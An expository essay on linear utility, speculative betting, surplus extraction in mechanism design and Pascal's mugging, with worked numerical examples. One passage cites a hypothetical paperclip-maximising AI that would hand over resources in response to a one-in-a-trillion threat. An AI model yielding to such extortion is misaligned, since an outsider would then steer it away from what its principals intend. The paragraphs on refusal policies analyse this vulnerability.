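Aumann's 1960 theorem also arrives at a linear index, but starts from transferable utility. Utility is unrestrictedly transferable only if any player can pass any amount of it to any other, and the giver's loss always equals the recipient's gain. The sum of the players' utilities then stays the same however they divide a given amount of money. A small example shows why this forces every player's utility to be linear in money when there are at least three players, but not when there are two.

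Suppose Ann gains 2ˢ − 1 in utility when she receives s units of money, and Bob loses 2ˢ − 1 when he pays s units. If Bob pays Ann 1 unit, she gains 1 and he loses 1. If he pays her 2 units, she gains 3 and he loses 3, and for 3 units, she gains 7 and he loses 7. The same formulas apply when Ann pays Bob, with s negative. Utility therefore always transfers between them one for one, though neither values money linearly. With only two people, whatever one pays the other receives, so Bob's curve can mirror Ann's.

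The symmetry fails when Carol is added. If Bob pays her 1 unit, he loses 1, so she must gain 1. If he pays 1 unit each to Ann and Carol, he loses 3 and Ann gains 1, so Carol must gain 2, which contradicts her gain of 1 from the same payment. To avoid the contradiction, Bob's loss from paying two people at once must equal the sum of his losses from paying each of them alone. An increasing function meets this requirement for all amounts only if it is linear.

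The demand is strong because it concerns the players' utilities themselves. Shubik explains that economists usually take transferable utility to mean only that some commodity changes hands at a constant rate of substitution for everyone involved. Lin, Logan and Eve meet this weaker condition among themselves, even though their indices differ. When the utilities in Aumann's theorem are expected-utility indices, as they must be if the players randomise and care about averages, linearity in money means risk neutrality.

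### Averaging a bidder's profit

Kaneko and Wooders caution that theories of how players share their gains may add further assumptions about utility, "sometimes hidden". Risk neutrality is often a hidden assumption in mechanism design. Theorists write a bidder's payoff as the value of the goods minus the payment, call it quasilinear, and average it over the bids that others might make. In doing so, they treat v(x) + m as the expected-utility index, usually without saying so.

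Some results hold without assuming indifference to risk. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, someone who values a painting at 100 can do no better than bid 100, whatever the others do. This follows from comparing sure outcomes one at a time, so Lin, Logan and Eve should all bid 100. Likewise, participants in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, of which this auction is a simple case, can do no better than report their values honestly.

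If winners pay their own bids, attitudes to risk matter. Suppose a bid of 60 for the painting has a 50% chance of winning and a bid of 80 has a 95% chance. The lower bid brings an average profit of 20 and the higher one 19, so Lin bids 60. Logan, who has wealth of 100 apart from the painting, bids 80 because he finds the lower bid as good as a sure gain of 18.3 and the higher bid as good as 18.9. Eve also bids 80, since the equivalent sure gains for her are 18.0 and 18.9. A theorist who knew only that the bidders had quasilinear preferences could not predict their bids.

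The mugger likewise can't tell whether a large promise will work just from knowing that a victim has quasilinear preferences, even if the numeraire has no upper limit. The mugger also needs an assumption about f. A large enough promise will work if f is linear, like Lin's, or otherwise unbounded, like Logan's, although Logan requires a far larger prize than Lin. Eve would sell anything she owns for enough of the numeraire, at the same prices as Lin, if she were sure of getting it. But for a one-in-a-million chance of a prize, she would never pay more than about 0.0001 units, however large the prize.

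## Large bets between parties with different beliefs

A linear index like Lin's can lead to enormous stakes even when the probabilities are moderate and everyone pays what they owe. Suppose Lin thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.6, while Max, who is also risk-neutral, thinks it is 0.5. Max sells Lin tickets for 0.55 each, and each ticket pays one unit of the numeraire if it rains. Lin expects to receive 0.6 per ticket and Max expects to pay out 0.5, so each expects to gain 0.05. Each therefore expects to gain 50 on a thousand tickets and 50,000 on a million. Both want to trade more, however many tickets they have already traded.

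Logan and Eve would each buy a limited number of tickets. If they share Lin's belief and each have 100 units of wealth, Logan buys 20.2 tickets and Eve buys 20.5. With 1,000 units each, Logan buys 202 and Eve still buys 20.5. All three rank sure bundles alike, so the unlimited stakes come from Lin's risk neutrality. Logan's index also has no upper limit, but it falls without limit as his wealth approaches zero, so he never buys enough tickets to lose all his wealth on a dry day.

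In *Optimal speculative trade among large traders*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2008) argue that risk-neutral traders with different beliefs about a future price would be willing to take "infinite bets" on it, and they call this a major obstacle to the study of speculation. In an earlier working paper (2005), they point out that quasilinear utility and unbounded transfers are both standard assumptions in mechanism design.

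Theorists rarely run into the problem because they usually assume a common prior, meaning that people with the same information would hold the same beliefs. If Lin and Max had a common prior, Max's eagerness to sell would suggest to Lin that he had seen a forecast she hadn't, and she would revise her belief. No-trade theorems show that, under standard assumptions, such reasoning eliminates purely speculative bets. Eliaz and Spiegler instead treat the disagreement as a difference of opinion, so neither person revises their belief after learning the other's.

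If the bettors can't borrow, their budgets limit the stakes. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) consider two risk-neutral people with one dollar each. One thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than 100 dollars a barrel in a year, and the other thinks the chance is 1/3. Each bets their dollar on the outcome they consider more likely, and the winner gets both dollars. Each then expects to have 4/3 dollars, which adds up to 8/3 dollars, although they have only two between them.

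Gilboa and colleagues doubt that such a trade should count as an improvement merely because both people want it. No single probability of expensive oil would make the bet attractive to both, so at least one of them must be mistaken. Gilboa and colleagues contrast this bet with a deal to fund an entrepreneur's company, which will either net 10 million dollars or lose the 1 million invested in it. The entrepreneur puts the chance of success at 0.9 but does not want to risk her own money. A risk-neutral investor who puts it at only 0.3 would still expect to gain 0.8 million by supplying the million in return for half the profit. Although they disagree, the deal would suit both of them under either belief. Lin and Max's bet can't be justified this way, because at any one probability of rain, one of them expects to lose whatever the other expects to gain.

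### The cost of manipulating the outcome

Risk aversion or a shortage of cash would limit the stakes, but Eliaz and Spiegler keep risk neutrality and unlimited transfers and look for another limit. In *A Mechanism-Design Approach to Speculative Trade* (2007), they study bets whose outcome one of the parties can influence. In one of their examples, a fashion retailer's contract with a supplier requires it to pay a penalty if its order for the coming season is too small. The two are in effect betting on demand, but they can't do so directly because only the retailer will observe demand, so the contract depends on the order.

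Suppose the retailer's profits, before any penalty, are as follows.

| | Strong demand | Weak demand |
|---|---|---|
| Large order | 50 | −10 |
| Small order | 20 | 10 |

The retailer puts the probability of strong demand at 0.6, and the supplier puts it at 0.5. Let T be the penalty for a small order. If the retailer places a small order only when demand is weak, the supplier expects to receive 0.5T on average and the retailer expects to pay 0.4T. Their combined expected gain is therefore 0.1T, which they can divide through a fixed fee from the supplier to the retailer. Eliaz and Spiegler observe that if the retailer could commit to ordering this way, "there is no upper bound on the stakes" that the two would want.

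But the retailer can't commit to placing a small order when demand is weak. A large order would cost it 20 in lost profit but avoid the penalty. If T is 25, the retailer will always place a large order, so the supplier will never collect. The largest penalty that works is 20, which gives a combined expected gain of 2. If the retailer were more pessimistic than the supplier, it would want to pay the supplier after a large order instead. That payment could go up to 30, the cost to the retailer of placing a small order when demand is strong.

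The parties may also keep their beliefs to themselves. Eliaz and Spiegler show that this causes no loss if manipulation is equally costly in both states. If both costs were 30, the two parties could submit sealed bids for the right to receive 30 from the other if the order is large, and split the proceeds. For any distribution of beliefs, this auction achieves all the gains possible given the threat of manipulation. Achieving these gains becomes harder as the two costs diverge, and no mechanism can achieve them if manipulation is free in one state.

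Their 2008 paper applies the idea to commodity traders large enough to move the price they are betting on. Suppose a buyer values a unit of the good at 1 and a seller can produce it for less. They can't sustain a bet in which the seller pays the buyer if they trade and the buyer pays the seller if they don't, because the buyer can always bring about a trade, at no loss, by offering a price of 1. A contract that pays the buyer the market price minus the seller's cost is sustainable, because a buyer who bids up the price gains from the contract exactly what they lose on the purchase. *Bargaining over bets* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2009) treats the more general case of two people who bet on the outcome of a game they are about to play.

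This approach keeps bets finite without changing anyone's attitude to risk, but only when someone can influence the outcome at a cost. It does not limit Lin and Max's bet on rain, because neither of them can affect the weather.

### Charging every buyer their full value

Differences in belief can also lead to large stakes when nobody intends to gamble. A seller has a good that one type of buyer values at 10 and another at 6, and cannot tell them apart. At a price of 6, both types buy, and the high type keeps a surplus of 4. Economists call this surplus an information rent because it comes from the seller not knowing the buyer's type. At a price of 10, the high type keeps no surplus and the low type doesn't buy.

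Now suppose everyone will later observe a public signal, such as the result of a market survey. High types think it will occur with probability 0.6, and low types with probability 0.4. The seller can offer two contracts. The first is the good at a flat price of 10. The second is the good at a price of 6 plus a side bet in which the buyer pays a further 12 if the signal occurs and receives 8 if it does not.

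The side bet has an expected value of 0.4 × (−12) + 0.6 × 8 = 0 for a low type, so a risk-neutral low type is willing to accept the second contract. For a high type, the expected value is 0.6 × (−12) + 0.4 × 8 = −4. A high type who poses as a low type saves 4 on the price but expects to lose 4 on the bet, so posing brings no gain, and a slightly larger bet would make it a loss. The seller receives 10 from high types and an average of 6 from low types, as much as if the seller knew their values.

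The size of the side bet depends on how far apart the beliefs are. If high types give the signal probability p and low types give it q, the buyer must lose 4(1 − q)/(p − q) when the signal occurs and gain 4q/(p − q) when it does not. Danau and Vinella (2016), in *On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design*, trace the equivalent formulas for a producer with unknown costs to Riordan and Sappington (1988).

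| High type's p | Low type's q | Loss if the signal occurs | Gain if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 102 | 98 |
| 0.501 | 0.499 | 1,002 | 998 |
| 0.5001 | 0.4999 | 10,002 | 9,998 |

As the beliefs converge, the stakes the seller needs to recover the same 4 grow without limit. The seller can still take the whole rent when the beliefs differ by one part in a million, provided that buyers are risk-neutral and can pay any amount. If the beliefs are identical, no side bet works and the high type keeps the rent.

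*Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist* (Cremer and McLean, 1985) gives sufficient conditions for a seller to extract the full surplus. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) identifies exactly which auctions allow it. If bidders with high values tend to expect high values from their rivals, the seller can use the rivals' bids in place of an outside signal. *Full Surplus Extraction and Consideration Sets* (Pastrian, 2025) describes a version in which bidders choose from a menu of entry fees before a second-price auction. Each bidder's fee depends only on what the other bidders do, so it does not change the incentive to bid honestly.

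With more than two types, the seller needs the types' beliefs to be convexly independent, which means that no type's belief is a weighted average of the other types' beliefs. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2019) outline the standard argument in *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction*. Under this condition, there is a bet for each type that breaks even on average under that type's beliefs and loses money on average under every other type's beliefs. The seller scales up the bet until its expected loss outweighs anything another type could gain by choosing the contract meant for that type.

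Extraction can fail without the condition, for example if there is also a middle type who values the good at 7 and gives the signal a probability of 0.5, the average of 0.4 and 0.6. A high type would gain 3 by getting the good for 7, so the middle type's side bet must cost a high type at least 3 on average. But if a bet on this signal breaks even on average for the middle type and costs a high type 3, it gains a low type 3. A low type could then get a good worth 6 at an expected cost of only 4. A signal with three or more possible outcomes would usually solve the problem, because three types' beliefs about it will almost always satisfy the condition.

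Neeman (2004), in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, separates the task into two steps. Suppose each of two agents thinks the other is of the same type with probability 2/3. The designer offers a lottery that pays an agent λ if the other is a low type and costs the agent 2λ if the other is a high type. A low type expects to break even on this lottery, while a high type expects to lose λ. A second lottery reverses the payoffs, so high types expect to break even and low types expect to lose λ. Agents reveal their beliefs by choosing between the lotteries, which costs them nothing on average, and the designer can make λ as large as necessary. Once the designer knows their beliefs, he charges them what people with those beliefs are willing to pay.

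The second step requires that a buyer's beliefs determine how much they value the good. Suppose some buyers value the good at 6 but, like high types, give the signal a probability of 0.6. Both groups expect the same cost from every side bet, but high types value the good at 4 more. Any contract that supplies the good and is acceptable to the other buyers therefore leaves a high type at least 4 better off. Larger stakes do not help the seller, because the two groups have the same beliefs.

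Economists disagree about how common such cases are. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, argue that full extraction is generically impossible when the family of possible beliefs is broad enough. Others reached the opposite conclusion using a different mathematical definition of "generic".

### What keeps the stakes down

McAfee and Reny extended the extraction result to infinitely many types and thought the result cast doubt on mechanism design as a model of real institutions. In much of the later literature, economists have looked for the assumption that produces it.

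Limited liability caps how much a contract can make someone lose. Danau and Vinella write it as a maximum loss of L in any outcome. If L is 20, the buyer can bear the bet that loses 12 but not the one that loses 102. With this cap, and beliefs equally far above and below one half, full extraction requires the beliefs to differ by at least 1/9. If L is only 6 and the beliefs are 0.6 and 0.4, the largest possible side bet makes the buyer either lose 6 or gain 4. It costs a high type 2 on average, so a seller who wants to serve both types has to leave the high type a rent of 2. If L is zero, no side bet is possible, and the high type keeps 4.

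When the signal has several possible outcomes, the seller can limit the largest loss by paying a reward for one outcome and imposing the same penalty for each of the others. Danau and Vinella find that three payment levels can work better than two when the contract has to deter types on both sides.

A cap also makes the timing of a buyer's protection against losses important. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) explains that *Full Extraction of the Surplus* requires only that a buyer not expect to lose when signing. Full extraction is generally impossible if buyers must not lose after the fact. The seller must also hide the signal until the buyer has chosen a contract, since nobody would accept a bet they already knew they had lost. *Randomly Wrong Signals* (2025) includes a single-buyer example in which a seller who hides the signal this way can collect all but an arbitrarily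 small part of the surplus.

Risk aversion has a similar effect, and Danau and Vinella note that one can regard limited liability as an extreme form of it. If a low type has Eve's exponential index, the bet that loses 12 or gains 8 is as bad as losing about 0.5 for certain, which the seller could offset with a small discount. The bet that loses 102 or gains 98 is as bad as losing about 44 for certain, more than ten times the rent the seller hopes to recover from a high type.

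Neeman reports a more general result by Robert. When bidders are risk-averse or have limited liability, the seller's profit from any given auction changes continuously with the probabilities. Bidders earn rents when their values are independent, so they still earn rents when their values are nearly independent. This eliminates the jump in the earlier example, where even the smallest difference in belief let the seller take everything.

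Budgets also limit the stakes, since a buyer with 50 units of the numeraire can't pay 6 for the good and another 102 on the side bet. Collusion is another limit. In an auction, each bidder's side bet depends on what the others report, so when the stakes are large, a bidder can transfer a lot of money to a rival by changing their own report. Two bidders who agree to share the proceeds can exploit this at the seller's expense. Laffont and Martimort showed that the possibility of such agreements restores continuity even if bidders are risk-neutral and can pay any amount.

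Large side bets also magnify small errors about beliefs. If the seller thinks low types give the signal a probability of 0.49 but they actually give it 0.50, low types expect to lose 2 from the bet that loses 102 or gains 98, so they refuse the contract. With the bet that loses 12 or gains 8, an error of the same size costs them only 0.2.

Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, study a designer who knows only that each type's belief lies somewhere in a set. The designer can still extract the full surplus if the sets are small. Suppose low types' beliefs lie between 0.39 and 0.41 and high types' between 0.59 and 0.61. The seller can set the mean of the side bet to zero at 0.41 and to −4 at 0.59 by making the two payments differ by about 22 instead of 20. Full extraction fails if the sets overlap. If either type might give the signal a probability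 of 0.5, a high type with that belief would accept any side bet that a low type with the same belief would accept. When the overlap is extensive enough, the designer can offer only one contract, and under further conditions the best one is a fixed payment.

These explanations do not fully account for how people sell things. *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (Amarante, 2003) quotes Crémer as saying that he would not use one of these auctions himself and that "The puzzle is to understand why". Crémer was not satisfied with the answer that the payments could be very high. High payments are a problem when bidders' values are only slightly correlated, but sellers use ordinary auctions even when the correlation is strong and moderate stakes would be enough. Amarante points to the rules of ordinary auctions, in which payments depend only on bids. Bids reveal what people think the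 good is worth, but to extract the surplus, the seller may also need to learn what they think about other bidders.

Recent work has explored weaker conditions for extraction and stronger protection for buyers. Pastrian considers buyers who think of posing as some types but not others, so a contract has to deter only the types who would consider choosing it. In the example with three types, if low types never think of posing as middle types, the middle type's side bet only has to deter high types, and full extraction is possible again.

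Lu and Zhang (2026), in *Payment Design under Belief Disagreement*, study a seller whose bidders misjudge one another, for instance because they overestimate how many people share their tastes. They rule out unrestricted side bets by requiring that an honest bidder never end up worse off, whatever the other bidders report. The seller can still profit from the difference in beliefs by choosing in which events bidders receive their rents. Suppose a bidder must expect a gain of 4 to bid honestly, and assigns probability 0.6 to an event whose true probability is 0.3. A payment of 6.67 in that event is worth 4 to the bidder and costs the seller only 2 on average. However, the same payment may tempt bidders of other types to misreport, especially if they also overestimate the event's probability.

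With this protection, the gains are modest. Lu and Zhang take the scale of prices from 1,000 eBay auctions of collectible coin sets and assume particular beliefs for the bidders. With four bidders who report their values in ten equally likely bands, their payment rule raises $20.91, while a second-price auction raises $16.84. Under a different assumption about beliefs, a first-price auction raises more than any subsidy-free rule that uses those bands and gives bidders reason to report honestly. But a more elaborate rule with different bands raises at least 40 cents more than the first-price auction.

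### How these bets differ from a mugging

The mugger's offer relies on the same arithmetic as the side bets. For a risk-neutral agent, a difference in belief of 0.02 with 200 units at stake matters as much as a difference of 0.2 with 20 at stake. Large enough stakes can make up for any nonzero difference, however small.

These bets are very different from the mugger's offer, however. The probabilities in the examples above are close to one half, so people can check them against experience. Lin, for example, could record how often it rains when she thinks the chance is 0.6. A court can also enforce the payments specified in the contracts. Lin and Max each sincerely expect to gain, whereas the mugger knows that the promise won't be kept.

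Enforcement also explains why budgets and limited liability work so well in economic theory. If Max has only 1,000 units and must prove that he can pay, he can't sell Lin a million tickets. A cap on losses wouldn't protect the mugger's victim, who stands to lose only the contents of a wallet, however large the promised reward. The cap would have to apply to the mugger's promise, but he doesn't have to show that he can pay.

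The mugger also decides whether to pay, so the victim is betting on an outcome that the other party controls. In Eliaz and Spiegler's model, the stakes can't exceed the cost of manipulating the outcome, so a mugger who can break his promise at no cost could not sustain a bet of any size with someone who understood his incentives. The victim in Bostrom's dialogue knows this and still assigns some probability to the mugger telling the truth.

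## How a mugger constructs an offer or a threat

Lin's index is v(x) + m, which makes it easy to work out how she responds to a mugger. He asks her to pay c units of the numeraire today and promises her M units tomorrow. She gives the promise a credence of p. If she refuses, she has v(x) + m. If she pays, she has v(x) + m − c + M with probability p and v(x) + m − c otherwise, which averages

v(x) + m − c + pM.

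She therefore pays if

pM > c.

Neither x nor m appears in this acceptance condition, so Lin gives the same answer whether she is rich or poor, as long as she can afford the price. If her credence is one in a million, she will pay one unit for any promise of more than a million units.

The mugger can also ask for an unwelcome act. Suppose it would change everything else in Lin's life from x to y. She performs it if

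pM > v(x) − v(y).

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* lists demands a mugger might make, such as spreading his new cult, spending a lifetime on a statistical analysis of the Bible, or helping to bomb some buildings. An agent with a quasilinear utility function would do any of these for a large enough finite promised reward. If an act lowers v by 1,000 and p is one in a million, a promise of more than a billion units is enough. If v always lies between L and H, a single promise of more than (H − L)/p units is enough for any act.

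Strictly, p is how much paying changes Lin's probability of receiving the prize. If she thinks she might receive it even if she refuses, she should subtract that probability from the probability of receiving it if she pays.

### Bostrom's mugger

To use the acceptance condition, a mugger finds a unit that the victim values linearly, gets the victim to state a credence p, sets a price c, and names a prize above c/p. The mugger in Bostrom's dialogue succeeds only after several failures. He threatens to shoot Pascal but has forgotten his gun. He then asks for Pascal's wallet, which contains 10 livres, and promises to return double the money the next day. Pascal refuses, so he promises ten times the money, and then 2,000 times.

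| Promise | Prize | Credence needed | Pascal's credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the money | 20 livres | 1 in 2 | not stated |
| Ten times the money | 100 livres | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 2,000 times the money | 20,000 livres | 1 in 2,000 | much less than 1 in 1,000 |
| Happy days of life | 1,000 quadrillion days | 1 in 1,000 quadrillion | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

The mugger arrives at his offer of 2,000 times the price by asking Pascal how likely the mugger is to keep his promise. Pascal says perhaps 1 in 1,000. At that probability, a promise of 20,000 livres has an expected value of 20 livres, twice the price of 10. But Pascal based his estimate on a debt of 100 livres. He thinks the mugger is much less likely to hand over 20,000, since he doubts that the man has so much money.

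The mugger therefore changes the unit of his offer to happy days of life, because he has heard that Pascal's utility function adds these up. Pascal confirms this and volunteers several other facts about his preferences, all of which help the mugger.

Pascal considers two happy days twice as good as one, and 2,000 twice as good as 1,000. The last of a quadrillion days is therefore as valuable to him as the first. He could still be risk-averse, but he says that he does not believe in risk aversion. Together, these views make his expected-utility index linear in happy days, like Lin's.

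Pascal also says that his utility function is unbounded. This guarantees that some prize exceeds c/p however small p is, so the mugger doesn't need to know in advance what credence Pascal will state. The mugging in the dialogue would also have worked with some bounded utility functions. If Pascal's had been linear up to 20 quadrillion days and flat beyond that, the mugger's promise would still have had an expected value of two days, in exchange for something worth one.

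Finally, Pascal rejects temporal discounting, so a happy day in the distant future is worth as much to him as one tomorrow. The promised days would last nearly 3 quadrillion years. If Pascal discounted the future at 1% a year, even an endless series of happy days would be worth only about 100 undiscounted happy years. Given his credence in the promise, its expected value would be less than a microsecond of happiness.

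The mugger remarks that Pascal's views on risk and discounting make things easier but aren't necessary. He claims he can deliver any finite amount of utility, so he can promise as much as he needs of whatever Pascal's index measures. Linearity does keep the numbers short. Suppose Logan, who has a logarithmic index, had total wealth worth 100 happy days. To get one day's worth from him at the credence Pascal eventually states, the mugger would have to promise a number of days with about 44 trillion digits.

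The mugger next asks Pascal for two credences. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magical powers at one in a quadrillion, and the chance that he both has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes that night at one in 10 quadrillion. The second answer covers every promise, "however extravagantly generous", so the mugger can choose the prize after hearing it.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* reports that the philosopher Peter Baumann objected to giving a probability before hearing the payout. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the dialogue with a Pascal who refuses to name a probability first. This Pascal compares the mugger's trick to a game in which the player who names the higher number wins and the mugger always goes second. If Pascal's credence falls fast enough as the prize grows, no prize will satisfy the acceptance condition.

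Hiller and Hasan also dispute the mugger's claim that his word must count at least a little in his favour. Someone who could hand out quadrillions of happy days would have little reason to ask for a wallet, whereas a swindler would have an obvious one, so the request is evidence against the mugger having such powers. This is a good reason to lower one's credence, but it doesn't defeat a mugger who can choose the prize afterwards, because if his request makes the story a million times less credible, he can offer a million times as many happy days.

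The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal. At a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would only break even. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which has an expected value of 100 days, 99 more than Pascal gives up. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who named the problem, thinks Bostrom's number is too small. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), he says he would put the chance of a random stranger having such powers below one in 10¹⁸. At that credence, 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) days would be worth less than one certain day, so a mugger would have to offer him more.

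### An unlimited promise and a limited wallet

The mugger can promise any number of happy days, but he can take only what Pascal has. Suppose Pascal has 10,000 happy days left. At Pascal's stated credence, the mugger needs to promise just over 10¹⁶ days to get the wallet and just over 10²⁰ to get the rest of Pascal's life. To demand 10,000 times as much, he only has to add four zeros to the number of days he promises.

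A finite promise is always enough for a given victim with a given credence, because the victim's means are finite. If everything Lin could lose is worth W to her and her credence in the promise is p, she will give it all up for any promise worth more than W/p. Borrowing would increase W, but W would remain finite because lenders want to be repaid. The numeraire needs to be unlimited only because p could be arbitrarily small.

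Hiller and Hasan compare the mugger with the house in a St. Petersburg game. In their dialogue, the house has to provide a coin and show Pascal stacks of cash before he plays. They cite the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who dismissed the game because anyone who offers it is lying about having an indefinitely large bank. This reply doesn't work against the mugger, because Pascal already thinks the man is almost certainly lying, and p is the small probability that he isn't.

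The mugging is also a bet between two people with different beliefs. Let r be the probability that the mugger himself assigns to having to pay. He expects to gain c − rM, while the victim expects to gain pM − c. Both are positive if

c/p < M < c/r.

When Max sells Lin tickets for 0.55 each, p is 0.6 and r is 0.5, so a ticket has to pay between 0.92 and 1.1 units for both of them to want the trade. The mugger knows he won't pay, so his r is zero and the promised payout, M, has no upper limit. Each zero he adds to it makes the deal look ten times better to Pascal and costs the mugger nothing.

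The mugger prefers to describe the deal as foreign trade, since livres are supposedly valuable in the Seventh Dimension, where he says he comes from. If his story were true, both sides would gain, because magic would make the happy days easy for him to provide. This makes the mugging harder to dismiss than Lin and Max's bet on rain, which depends on their disagreement. Even if Pascal and the mugger both gave the story a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, both would still expect to gain.

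### Threats

The problem originally took the form of a threat. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging: Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars. He claims that our world is a computer simulation and threatens to use magic powers from outside it to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he gets the money. In this notation, 3^3 is 27 and 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. The next number, 3^^^3, is a tower of exponents made of that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger.

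Let D be the threatened harm, measured in the numeraire, and let p now be the amount by which paying lowers the probability of the harm. Lin pays if pD > c, which is the same condition as before with a harm in place of a prize.

Some commenters on the post objected that the stranger might kill the people even if he got the money, or might kill them only if he got it, so the possibilities should cancel out. Yudkowsky replied that an agent that calculates the probabilities has no reason to find them exactly equal. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, any difference will outweigh everything else the agent cares about. Another commenter suggested that the stranger threaten 3^^^^3 units of disutility without saying how he would cause it. This threat closely parallels the promise of utility in Bostrom's dialogue, and it avoids the objection that each additional death might matter less than the one before.

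A threat of this kind works only if utility is unbounded below. If Bostrom's Pascal values only his own happy days and has 10,000 of them left, the worst the mugger can do is take them all. Pascal should give up one day to avoid this only if doing so lowers the chance of it by more than 1 in 10,000. To get money from him when his credence in the threat is much lower, the mugger must threaten something that can keep getting worse, such as days of suffering or the deaths of other people.

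Eve's exponential index has an upper limit, which protects her from extravagant promises, but it has no lower limit, so she may still be vulnerable to threats. Each further loss hurts her more than the last. Lin will pay one unit to remove a one-in-a-million chance of losing more than a million units, while Eve will pay one unit to remove the same chance of losing only 922, assuming she can go that far into debt.

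The symmetry between promises and threats also appears in more general results. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), Peter de Blanc proves a theorem about utility functions that are unbounded above and gets the corresponding result for functions that are unbounded below by changing the sign.

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine an AI that cares only about the number of paperclips in the universe. They suggest it would hand over a small amount of resources if it had even a one-in-a-trillion credence in someone's threat to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale.

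### Refusing as a policy

A natural reply is that one should never give in to threats, because people stop making threats that don't work. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers an ordinary case of blackmail, in which a blackmailer releases a computer virus and demands money to stop it. An agent following causal decision theory chooses the act with the best effects from that point on, so it pays. But a designer following the same theory would build an agent that refuses, since blackmailers have less reason to target such an agent. The paper argues that an agent should pick the best policy, meaning a rule about what to do in each situation it might face, and then follow it.

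Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar conclusion in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Their agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure recommended paying or refusing, including how that would affect anyone who predicts its behaviour. Suppose a blackmailer will cause 1 million dollars of damage unless the victim pays 1,000 dollars. The blackmailer targets people she expects to pay, but her predictions are sometimes wrong. If she blackmails everyone who would pay and only 0.09% of those who would refuse, payers lose 1,000 dollars each and refusers lose 900 dollars on average.

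Refusing is slightly better than paying here, but only because the damage is limited. If the damage exceeded about 1.1 million dollars, those who refuse would lose more on average than those who pay, and the mugger can always threaten a larger harm.

Let d be the amount by which a policy of refusing raises the overall probability of the harm, after allowing for the threats it deters. Refusing is the better policy if dD is less than the payments it saves. If d is positive, a large enough D makes refusing worse. Otherwise, refusing is better for every D.

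For threats of magical mass murder, it is hard to say whether d is positive or negative. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2007 post suggested that heeding such threats would encourage people to use them for manipulation, which would interfere with responding to a real one. If so, d could be negative, and even Lin should refuse. But her decision would then depend on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, and hardly at all on the money she saves by discouraging swindlers.

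The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to the policy of refusing even in ordinary cases. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar and who knows they will never face a similar choice again. He thinks this person should obviously pay. Being the kind of person who refuses would have made the blackmail less likely, but it has already happened. Schwarz adds that caring about not giving in can also deter blackmailers. A proud or vengeful person who would rather suffer than submit is an equally poor target.

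Miller and colleagues make the related suggestion that an agent could publicly change its utility function so that giving in to blackmail carries a large penalty. This may work against ordinary blackmailers, but a finite penalty does not protect a quasilinear agent from the mugger. If giving in lowers v by K, the agent pays when pD > c + K, so the mugger need only threaten a loss greater than (c + K)/p. With p at one in a million, a price of one unit and a penalty of a million units, a threat of just over a trillion units is enough. To be safe at every p, the agent would need a rule against giving in that no amount of the numeraire can outweigh, and a utility function of the form v(x) + m cannot represent such a rule.

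An agent that refuses threats also has to distinguish them from offers. Miller and colleagues ask how blackmail differs from a barista withholding a coffee until the customer pays $3.95. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* argues that payoffs alone don't distinguish the two, since not blowing up someone's car could pass for a charitable gift. Suppose Lin can pay 5 units and have a car, or pay nothing and have no car. This is a threat if the car is already hers and a sale if it belongs to a dealer. Expected-utility theory treats the two choices alike because it compares only the outcomes.

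Even if an agent can tell threats from promises, the case for refusing threats does not extend to promises. A threat creates a danger that would not otherwise exist, so the agent benefits if people stop making threats. But a risk-neutral agent loses offers it considers good if people stop making promises. Pascal calculates that each such offer is worth 99 happy days, so he should welcome a reputation that attracts more muggers. *Pascal's Muggle* restates the problem as an offer in which the stranger will save a vast number of lives in return for five dollars, so an agent that refuses all threats could still pay him.

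### A mugger who only warns

Balfour (2020), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, describes a mugger who neither promises nor threatens anything. A stranger in a pub tells a modern descendant of Pascal that humanity will soon die out unless he buys the stranger a pint. The stranger says a secret organisation is preparing a deadly plague, and the brewery that makes the beer is close to completing a vaccine but will have to stop work unless it gets another £2 for its electricity bill. He insists that he is only passing on a warning.

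Pascal's credence that the plague is real is one in a billion. If it is real, he thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the pint will make the difference. His credence in the whole story is therefore one in a quadrillion.

The size of the prize comes from published estimates rather than the mugger's word. If the Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for about a century, there will be 10 quadrillion future lives. The pint saves ten of these lives in expectation, and Pascal values other people's happiness as much as his own. He objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early for some other reason. The pint would still save a tenth of a life in expectation, or 2,000 days if a life lasts 20,000 days, and Pascal buys it.

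A policy of refusing threats doesn't affect this danger. The people preparing the plague want nothing from Pascal, so his reputation for refusing won't change their plans. He could discourage dishonest strangers by ignoring anyone who stands to gain from a warning, but then he would also have to ignore a mechanic who says his brakes need replacing.

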